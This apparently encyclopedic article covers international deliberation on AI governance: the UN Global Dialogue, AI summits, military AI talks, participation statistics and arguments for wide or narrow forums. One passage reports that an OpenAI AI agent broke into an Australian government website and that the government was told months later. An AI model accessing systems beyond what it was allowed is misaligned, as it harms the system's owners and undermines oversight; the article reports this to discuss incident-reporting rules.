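# Inclusive International Deliberation on AI and Uneven Understanding of the Technology

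## Where do governments discuss AI, and who takes part?

International deliberation on artificial intelligence is discussion among governments, joined by experts, companies and citizens' groups, about what the technology may do to people and what rules it needs. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, issued principles for AI in 2019, and government experts in Geneva have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Most other forums date from 2023 or later, after chatbots brought the technology to public attention. In one week of September 2026, AI came up in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a meeting of the American and Chinese presidents.

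Governments enter these discussions with unequal access to the computing infrastructure behind AI. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such data centres. Most delegates therefore discuss systems that foreign companies build and run.

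Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. A frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by 2026. AI literacy is knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, how they affect people, and how to judge claims about them. A foreign minister can have it without being able to write code. Capacity-building is the diplomats' term for the training, funding, equipment and institutions that help a state develop, assess or govern AI. Deliberation is discussion in which participants weigh evidence and reasons before they reach a view. It differs from bargaining, where sides trade concessions, and from polling, which records the views people already hold. Few international meetings are deliberation from start to finish. For example, a minister may simply read out a statement that officials cleared a week earlier.

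### The United Nations and civilian AI

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum with the widest membership. The UN General Assembly set it up in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), as an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. All 193 member states may attend, as may companies, universities, technical bodies and civil society groups. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, pick the main topics and write a summary at the end, but the Dialogue makes no rules. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue, this is deliberate and lets every country take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal negotiation.

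The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second session is set for New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation that led to the Dialogue. During that review, the General Assembly may reconsider whether the Dialogue should continue on its present terms.

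Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or employer and none from the UN's staff. More than 2,600 people applied, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Governments have no seats on the Panel but hear its findings at the Dialogue.

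### Summits, a new organisation and bilateral talks

Outside the UN, the best-known forum is the series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the next in May 2024, France hosted one in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The host government sets the agenda and the guest list, and France did not invite Russia. The summits produce declarations that have no legal force and that governments may decline to sign. The subject has widened since Bletchley, which concentrated on the dangers of frontier AI. The French organisers gave more room to access, jobs and energy use, and specialists in AI safety complained that they had pushed the original purpose aside. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research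 institute SIPRI, records that 62 states, the African Union and the European Union signed the Paris declaration. The signatories included China but not the United States or Britain, which had founded the series.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year before (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos are among the founding members, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Under the agreement, the organization is an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. Its powers are less clear. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists broad aims,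 such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but no voting rules or authority over members.

The narrowest forum is direct talks between the United States and China. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Xi and President Trump then discussed AI, trade and security at the White House on 24 September. The two governments can reach agreements without anyone else taking part, even though their countries' companies lead the field.

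### Military AI

The General Assembly confined the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to non-military matters, so states discuss AI in war elsewhere. The oldest venue is a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2017 the group has led the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate the elements of a possible agreement, and it left open whether that agreement would be binding.

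A broader conversation takes place at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023 outside the UN. Governments attend with researchers and companies, and the organisers also hold regional consultations. The summits have produced non-binding documents, including a "Call to Action" in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" in 2024. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the two countries' proposal to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI, open to all states, academics, industry and civil society. The vote was 167 to 5, with the United States against.

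UN members discussed military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, under the UN's disarmament office. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices. Participants could share views but not make decisions. They considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges but reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Most agreed that they should keep meeting. The United States did not attend.

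The Security Council differs in law because its decisions can bind every UN member. It has 15 members, five of them permanent with a veto. It has met on AI every year since 2023, but South Korea, which convened the 2025 meeting, did not seek a decision, and the session of 23 September 2026, chaired by the French foreign minister, also consisted of briefings and national positions. The briefers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies build frontier models, as well as Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Bengio. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France wanted an international framework and China called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any global regulator and advised governments to build their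 own expertise.

### Participation in numbers

The first Global Dialogue was well attended, with delegations from 163 countries, about 84 per cent of the UN's membership. More than 3,000 people took part, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers, and over 1,000 organisations were represented. By comparison, 96 states joined the UN's May 2025 consultations in New York on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject. In the months before the Dialogue, 1,532 organisations and individuals sent written submissions.

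Attention to AI has grown even faster than attendance. At the close of the 2026 General Debate, the yearly round of national speeches in the General Assembly, its chair, Foreign Minister Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, announced that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. Reuters reported the count in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). About two thirds of the world's governments therefore chose to spend some of their limited speaking time on AI. The count does not distinguish considered positions from passing mentions or measure how much any speaker knew.

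Of 40 countries in a 2025 index of AI safety, only six had signed all five of the main international declarations on the subject. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based organisation, took this as a sign of a severe lack of participation in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which argues for a system centred on the UN. But a government may not have signed a declaration because nobody invited it, because it had no staff to study the text, or because it read the text and disagreed. Britain and the United States attended the Paris summit and refused to sign its declaration, and a count of signatures does not distinguish them from a country that never received the draft.

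The same difficulty runs through the most quoted number in the field, the 118 countries that supposedly have no part in governing AI. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body, a group of experts whom the Secretary-General had convened the year before, chose seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted which member states had endorsed each one:

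- the AI principles of the OECD (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

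Seven countries were party to everything on the list, 68 to at least one item but not all, and 118 to none.

The result depends partly on which initiatives were counted. Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) scored seven, and no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own statement. The G20 principles also came from a group with fixed membership. The advisory body left out initiatives in which the 118 did take part, namely UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all UNESCO member states adopted, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. It also excluded regional initiatives, and it did not credit a country when only the African Union or the European Union had endorsed an initiative.

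So the 118 are the states that, by the middle of 2024, had endorsed none of seven selected documents, most of them written by rich countries. That is still worth knowing, above all for its geography:

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
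| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

All but one of the 118 countries belong to the African, Asia-Pacific, or Latin American and Caribbean groups. These groups largely coincide with the Global South, diplomats' term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific.

The 118 figure lost its qualifications as it was repeated. A UN press release described the 118 countries as "missing altogether", according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. A year later the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) said that they were not party to any significant initiative. By January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij described them as "excluded" from existing initiatives, which implies that somebody kept them out. By then the figure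 was also out of date, because the General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus and 62 states had signed in Paris. Only 75 member states lie outside the 118, so even if all of them sent delegations to Geneva, well over 80 of the 163 delegations there must have come from the 118.

### Attending, speaking and influencing

A government may gain very little from attending a meeting unless it can also influence the agenda, text or outcome, which is what makes participation meaningful. The UN's FAQ sets a similar standard, defining inclusion as a genuine opportunity to contribute and to see the contribution reflected in the outcome. Guterres told the opening session that the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table for the first time. That is a fair claim about attendance, but separate evidence is needed to show that countries spoke or had influence.

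Small delegations had some trouble following the proceedings. The Geneva programme packed 12 official sessions and 59 side events into two days, with up to two thematic discussions at the same time. The organisers say they designed it with smaller delegations in mind, but a country that sent one person had to choose between simultaneous sessions. To contribute, a delegation also needs a position to present, and the best evidence on which states have one comes from discussions of military AI. For a 2025 report, Guterres invited all states to submit their views on AI in the military domain, and 31 member states did so. A similar invitation on autonomous weapons the year before had drawn replies from 73. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons, the older subject. Visas and air fares cannot explain why some 160 governments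 did not send written views on military AI. They may have had other priorities or too few specialists.

Influence is the hardest of the three to see. One small test is to compare the written submissions to the Dialogue with the co-chairs' summary. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most others, such as companies and civil society organisations, ranked safety first. The summary gave capacity a prominent place. It called for countries to build capacity as well as gain access to AI, and named computing power, data and skills among the divides that shape which countries can develop and govern the technology. Governments therefore got a good part of the wording they had asked for, but they had less success on resources. Guterres announced a UN-supported network for exchange on capacity-building, but he was still pressing for a global fund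 for AI. The summary also contains only the co-chairs' own observations and does not commit any government to action.

Some states can influence AI governance without attending the discussions. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, and told the Security Council in the same week that global governance would stifle innovation. A year later Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States gives up little by its absence because it is home to several of the leading companies, and a rule it has not accepted would not cover much of frontier AI, whereas a small state that stays away goes unheard. The 178 member states outside the Security Council have no vote there, and company executives addressed it in September as invited speakers. At that session Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the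 Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries must not be mere recipients of standards they had little part in shaping.

### What keeps people out of the room

Meeting in Geneva makes it harder for some governments to take part. Every UN member has a mission in New York, but some have none in Geneva, where the CCW experts meet and where the UN held both the June exchanges on military AI and the first Dialogue. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states chose Geneva for the June exchanges to draw on the expertise built up there over ten years of talks on autonomous weapons.

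Travel funding is scarce and depends on voluntary contributions. The General Assembly told the UN Secretariat to support the Dialogue within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to pay for participants from developing countries. The UN lists four contributors for the first session: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. Their support went to applicants selected through a global call. No funding is guaranteed for the 2027 session in New York.

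People who can afford to travel may still lack a visa. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises what several civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, requested for the next session after reviewing the first. They want practical help with visas for participants from the Global South, and they want the organisers to confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead. A speaking slot confirmed only a few days before the meeting is of little use to someone who still has to apply for a visa. The report does not count refused visas or missed slots, so the size of the problem is unknown.

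The coalitions also asked that the plenary slots for developing countries include civil society organisations, and that people who cannot take the floor have another way to contribute. Written submissions already offer one, but the portal closed on 30 April 2026, two months before the Scientific Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. People who could take part only in writing therefore had to do so before the main evidence appeared, while delegates had five days to read it.

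Language may also be a barrier, though this is less well documented. The UN works in six official languages, so many delegates discuss a technical subject in their second or third language. The coalitions raised language mostly as an issue for the data and models used to build AI systems, and less as a problem in the meeting itself. Even fluent speakers face the problem that the bodies writing AI standards have no agreed definitions of terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", as the advisory body pointed out in 2024.

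Accreditation rules sort people by the organisation behind them. For journalists, ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July* (2026) stated that individuals without a formal organisational affiliation could not take part, so a freelance reporter without a letter from an outlet could not attend. The UN also describes the Dialogue's other participants by category, as governments, the private sector, civil society, academia, "and others". The 40 scientists on the Panel serve in a personal capacity. A member of the public acting in that capacity could send a written submission to the Dialogue before the April deadline and watch the livestream in July.

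## Why should countries that do not build advanced AI help set the rules?

Most of the countries that sent delegations to Geneva in July 2026 have no company that builds frontier models. Diplomats and scholars give four reasons for including these countries in the talks: rules with gaps fail, people deserve a say in rules that affect them, builders lack knowledge that others have, and governments keep to rules they helped write. These reasons do not all justify the same kind of participation. For instance, a country can supply knowledge by answering a questionnaire, but it needs to take part in the drafting to have a say in the rules.

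### Rules with gaps

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls effectiveness perhaps the strongest argument for including these countries. He writes that a regime for AI must be global to work, both for the same reason as one for climate change or pandemics and because bad actors can move or hide, as terrorists and hackers do. Companies can also move to countries with looser rules. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body that counted the 118 countries outside the main initiatives, so he is not a neutral observer.

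An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) belonging to OpenAI recently broke into an Australian government website. 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government months later, in a message to a general email address. An agreement on incident reporting made only among countries with frontier developers would not have required anyone to warn Australia. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports two related requests made at the Security Council in September. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting them. OpenAI's Altman asked for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new threats.

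The argument for including these countries is weaker for rules about how companies develop models. A requirement to test a model before release needs the consent of the government that has power over the developer, and very few governments have that power. Who drafts a rule also matters less than it first appears. To close a gap, a country must adopt and enforce the rule, but it does not need to have helped write it.

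There is also less evidence of cross-border harm than the speeches suggest. The World Internet Conference, which argues that no country can contain the risks of AI alone, cites the EU cybersecurity agency's count of 11,079 cyberattacks between July 2023 and June 2024. Only 322, about 3 per cent, affected more than one EU member state. The count includes attacks that did not use AI, and an attack with victims in one country may still come from another.

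The worry about companies moving has some basis. In September 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina promised the UN General Assembly that his country would not regulate AI pre-emptively, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this and the other national statements discussed below. A frontier developer might still not move for such terms, because it would also need data centres, electricity and staff.

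### A say for those affected

Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, made the argument from legitimacy when she told the General Assembly that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

Countries without frontier AI developers face an uncomfortable choice, according to Uppsala University (2026). They can adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, which may restrict the service or hold back the best models. Or they can limit their use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European AI Forum, an industry group, called this a reminder of how much Europe needs its own technology in its press release *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026). The restriction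 ended on 1 July, but it showed that even rich countries can lose access because of a decision they have no vote in.

A country can be affected by a rule without being bound by it. Compulsory testing before release would put duties on a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, and none on Barbados. If only those with duties should write the rule, few would take part. Mottley relies on the wider principle that everyone affected should have a say, which governments do not usually apply. Kenya, for example, has no vote on American interest rates, though they affect what it pays to borrow. Supporters of wide participation can answer that AI carries much higher stakes. Hürriyet Daily News quotes Amodei's warning to the Security Council that poorly managed AI could pose "a risk to humanity as a whole", and if he is right, the comparison with interest rates fails.

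Under a more radical version of the argument, countries would have unequal duties as well as an equal voice. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a written submission to the Dialogue, would make "common but differentiated responsibilities" the basic norm. The phrase comes from environmental law, where all countries share a duty to deal with climate change, but those that did most to cause it and are most able to act carry more of the burden. The Forum reasons that the Global South has borne most of the long-term costs of the digital economy. States that build frontier models have a reason to resist the idea, since they would carry more of the burden.

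Giving a government a seat may also do little for the people it governs. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted governments accountable to the public to help make them, but many UN members have no competitive elections. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that hierarchies of power exist within countries as well as between them. They want formal routes for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities. They write that this evidence now goes into a process whose terms senior officials largely set.

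### Knowledge that builders lack

Developers design for conditions that they know. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries often rely on systems whose makers trained them on Western data, and that these systems cope badly with local infrastructure and customs. They also show how the place where people write a policy affects which dangers it covers. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by the degree of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union's strategy of July 2024 sorts risks by what they damage:

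- the environment, for example through electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies
- the fair working of AI systems, through bias, discrimination and poor data protection
- the structure of society, through unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- African values, through disinformation, attacks on democracy and the loss of native knowledge

The European scheme has no heading for water supplies, and nothing in it would lead a negotiator to consider the workers who label the data companies use to train models. A research centre in Delhi and an international coalition concerned with human rights online (CCG and GNI, 2026) asked the Dialogue to address the exploitation of these workers and its unequal effects on women and men.

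This is a good argument for asking these countries what they know, but a weaker one for giving every state a vote. Dozens of African experts contributed to the African Union's AI strategy without a global negotiation, and anyone drafting an international text can read it. Governments also do not always pass on what their citizens know. Okolo and Raji note that one of the AI bills before Nigeria's parliament contains nothing on sustainability or inclusive growth, although the OECD's principles cover both. Local knowledge also helps more with some questions than with others. It can show how a lending algorithm treats farmers without bank records, but it is unlikely to settle whether a new model can evade its testers.

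### Following rules one helped to write

The idea that states comply more readily with rules they helped make is the least well supported of the four. The closest thing to evidence comes from Chesterman, who writes that human rights norms developed in the twentieth century largely because governments chose to start with commitments that many states joined but that required little of them. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not a treaty, and binding covenants followed in 1966. On this model, the Dialogue's vague summary would be a reasonable first step.

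However, eighteen years is a long time in AI, and the example does not separate the effect of drafting a rule from the effect of agreeing with it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is evidence to the contrary. About two dozen governments signed it in 1987, and every UN member eventually joined. Chesterman himself calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

Governments also abandon rules they made on their own. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. The next administration declined to enforce the controls. Even when states comply with international rules, those rules may not bind the companies that matter most. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making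 their own digital laws comply with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

Governments that feel shut out of one forum may put their effort into another. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Security Council against letting a handful of companies or capitals make the decisions about AI. In the same speech, he praised China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, of which Pakistan is a founding member. Pakistan has close ties with China and might have joined anyway, so the speech is only weak evidence that exclusion leads governments to other forums.

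### The case for a small group

There is a serious case for letting a small group make the decisions, and many of its supporters care about inclusion. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) studied how to put the summits that began at Bletchley on a firmer footing. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, they argue that a summit open to every country would carry weight across the world but would be more complex, less focused and slower to find agreement. The existing summits had been quick by diplomatic standards. Within about six months of the Bletchley meeting, governments at Seoul had secured promises from leading companies to present plans for managing risk by the Paris summit. By contrast, governments took up autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a text, and still have no agreement.

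Agreements reached quickly can still be weak, though. The companies' promises at Seoul were voluntary. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed the safety institutes they set up after Bletchley, and many people who attended the Paris summit described it as closer to a trade show. Chesterman finds that nearly all international norms on AI are non-binding, so weak texts are not peculiar to the UN. Even so, the most prominent treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, came from a regional organisation rather than a global one.

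The harder objection to answer is that these countries have little control over the technology. Because so few companies build frontier AI, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, while a treaty among the other 191 UN members would cover very few. Chesterman adds that in talks on autonomous weapons, the states most able to deploy them have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. A wide forum can therefore produce an agreement signed mainly by the states with the least influence over the technology.

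Some governments without frontier AI developers think they have leverage. At the General Assembly, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister made a similar connection to Africa's mineral resources. Neither threatened to withhold anything, and it is unclear how far a government could use mineral exports to gain influence over software.

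The United States objects to global rules on AI, however many countries write them. According to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for Xinhua's Chinese service, Kratsios told the Security Council that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, and that rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause. Governments at that session also meant different things by "inclusive". Russia's delegate wanted dialogue to rest on inclusion and consensus, but also to remain intergovernmental, with each state deciding its own controls, which would exclude companies, scientists and citizens' groups.

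The last worry is that broad deliberation draws attention away from the most severe risks. The Dialogue provides some evidence for this. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which reproduces the core of the co-chairs' summary, lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides in capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include loss of control over AI systems or their use to make weapons of mass destruction. CCG and GNI had urged the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and to give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

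Other groups from the Global South and civil society asked for international limits on dangerous uses of AI. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from April, described agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable anywhere, as a critical outcome for the first session. The read-out that CADE summarises proposed banning AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, along with social scoring and mass biometric surveillance. Groups from outside the leading countries had therefore raised severe risks, which dropped out of the summary because the governments in the room gave them less weight.

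### Who is present and what they discuss

The clearest evidence that the choice of participants changes the agenda comes from the submissions to the Dialogue, in which only governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Many of the people and organisations that ranked safety first therefore probably live in the same regions as the governments that ranked capacity first, so the split is probably not simply between poor countries that want the technology and rich ones that fear it. This is an inference, because the published results do not break down priorities by region and type of participant together.

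The ranking also does not represent public opinion in any country, because anyone could answer. One respondent may have used "safety" to mean protecting children from chatbots, and another to mean preventing biological attacks. ITU lists transparency, accountability and human oversight among the other high-ranking themes. It also reports that in over 500 submissions, about a third of the total, respondents wanted the process to continue after July.

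Governments' official statements in Geneva fit the ranking. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compared them. The Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Türkiye or Japan, so the omission does not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. The scholars found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Universal access to the technology was the recurring theme, and the scholars thought governments might make real commitments on it.

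Aneja and Gupta object to that emphasis. They argue that the Dialogue treated more AI as desirable in itself and a lack of it as a deficit, and so passed over the question of who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They also complain that the Dialogue largely left out warfare, but it did so because its mandate was non-military.

The discussion at the Security Council eleven weeks later was different. Bengio spoke of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and two heads of frontier companies raised similar concerns. This was partly because the Council's job is international security, but who was invited also mattered. Participants have also shaped the agenda at the summits. When India hosted in 2026, it shifted the emphasis to impact and to sharing the benefits among nations.

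### Six governments in New York

Governments outside the leading group take different positions. The table shows what six of them told the UN in September 2026. Dar spoke in the Security Council and the others in the General Debate.

| Country | Speaker | Position | Common international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Prime Minister Mia Mottley | Every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules | Yes |
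| Türkiye | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | A UN convention on AI is long overdue | Yes, by treaty |
| Pakistan | Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar | Universal forums under the UN, and no "gatekeeping" in the name of safety | Yes, on conditions |
| India | External Affairs Minister S. Jaishankar | Each nation has the right to develop its own models and strategies | Stresses national choice |
| Nigeria | Vice President Kashim Shettima, for President Bola Tinubu | No surrender of "our technological future to paranoia" | Wary of a risk-first approach |
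| Argentina | President Javier Milei | No pre-emptive regulation | Opposed to regulating in advance |

These are short extracts from longer speeches, and a country's full policy may be more complicated, but the differences are large. Milei objects to government control itself, which he described as letting some people limit what everyone else can create. Jaishankar's concern was who decides, which leaves India free to regulate as strictly as it likes. Shettima acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed this against its uses in health care, education and farming. At a dinner summarised in New America's *AI, Sovereignty, and Global Inequality* (2024), specialists had described the contrast as one between fear of "misuse" in rich countries and fear of "missed use" elsewhere. They also noted a growing view that this contrast is false, since citizens of the Global South value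 rights such as privacy too.

Pakistan's warning is the most interesting of the six because it came with support for caution. Dar said that Pakistan took seriously the calls for "pacing", which means slowing the development of frontier models, or advancing in steps, so that safety work can keep up. But he argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion".

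This objection is stronger against some measures than others. A limit on how fast the leading companies train new models would, if anything, let others catch up. A limit on who may buy advanced chips or use an existing model would shut them out, and the American restriction in June was of that second type. Dar's warning is therefore a reason to look closely at the form a slowdown takes, but it does not amount to opposition to all restraint. Pakistan is an outsider on frontier AI but one of nine nuclear-armed states. In November, a Pakistani diplomat told the Security Council that humans must control decisions on the use of nuclear weapons and that nobody should use AI to target nuclear command systems, as Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports.

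Two days before Dar spoke, Finland and Norway launched an appeal that tried to answer such fears. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

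The text says that governments must strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. These resources would help a country judge a foreign model, but they do not include the model itself, which is closer to what Dar was asking for.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the appeal at its launch. They included the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan and the foreign minister of Türkiye, but nobody from Latin America or the Caribbean. Of the six countries in the table, only Türkiye was represented. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing, and that the appeal is not binding and specifies no thresholds.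 The appeal has more regional variety than the early summit declarations but less power over the companies concerned.

### Combining a small group with a wide one

Several proposals try to keep the speed of a small group without excluding everyone else. The most detailed comes from Velasco and colleagues, who would split the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would negotiate the governance of advanced AI, with leading companies as members or observers. Countries would qualify for this track by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their legal power over frontier developers, their concentration of experts or their regulations. In Track 2, a broader set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

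The paper's provisional list for Track 1 has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the 16 seats go to the EU and its member states, and none go to Africa or Latin America. Kenya is missing even though it belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes at the time. However, the paper names geographical diversity as a factor to consider and warns against criteria that look biased.

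The right to host would rotate between regions, but only Track 1 countries could bid, so with this list the summit could never go to Africa or Latin America. Track 1 members would also run the committee that helps choose the guests for Track 2. The biggest problem is that only the core group would discuss the dangers of AI, while the wider group would discuss its benefits. That is hard to reconcile with the argument from effectiveness, since an accident or attack can also harm countries outside Track 1. The authors reply that countries with fewer resources already discuss broader AI issues in global institutions, and that the summits should not duplicate that work.

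The G7 tried a looser arrangement in 2026, when France, as host, involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Such partners attend at the host's invitation, and the next host need not invite them. Britain plans to use another limited club, the G20, during its presidency in 2027. Its foreign secretary told the Security Council that Britain would work towards a single set of global principles and standards, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 is broader than the G7, since it includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, but most governments would still receive the principles after others had agreed them.

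Aneja and Gupta would instead change the wide forum. They propose a hub-and-spoke structure in which recurring regional meetings, not just one-off consultations, have the money and mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities over time. This would give consultation more weight, but it leaves open how the Dialogue could influence the states and companies that stay away.

Another solution is to vary the membership by subject. Amodei proposed to the Security Council narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying what states and companies do. Many countries would need to join such a ban because an attacker could work from anywhere, and it is simple enough for a large group to agree on. Testing methods require specialists and access to the models, so a few governments could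 develop them first. Amodei runs a company that such rules would bind, and the scheme would leave much of the technical work to those who already have the expertise. Still, under this scheme, wide participation need not come at the expense of attention to severe risks.

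## How much do people in different countries understand about AI?

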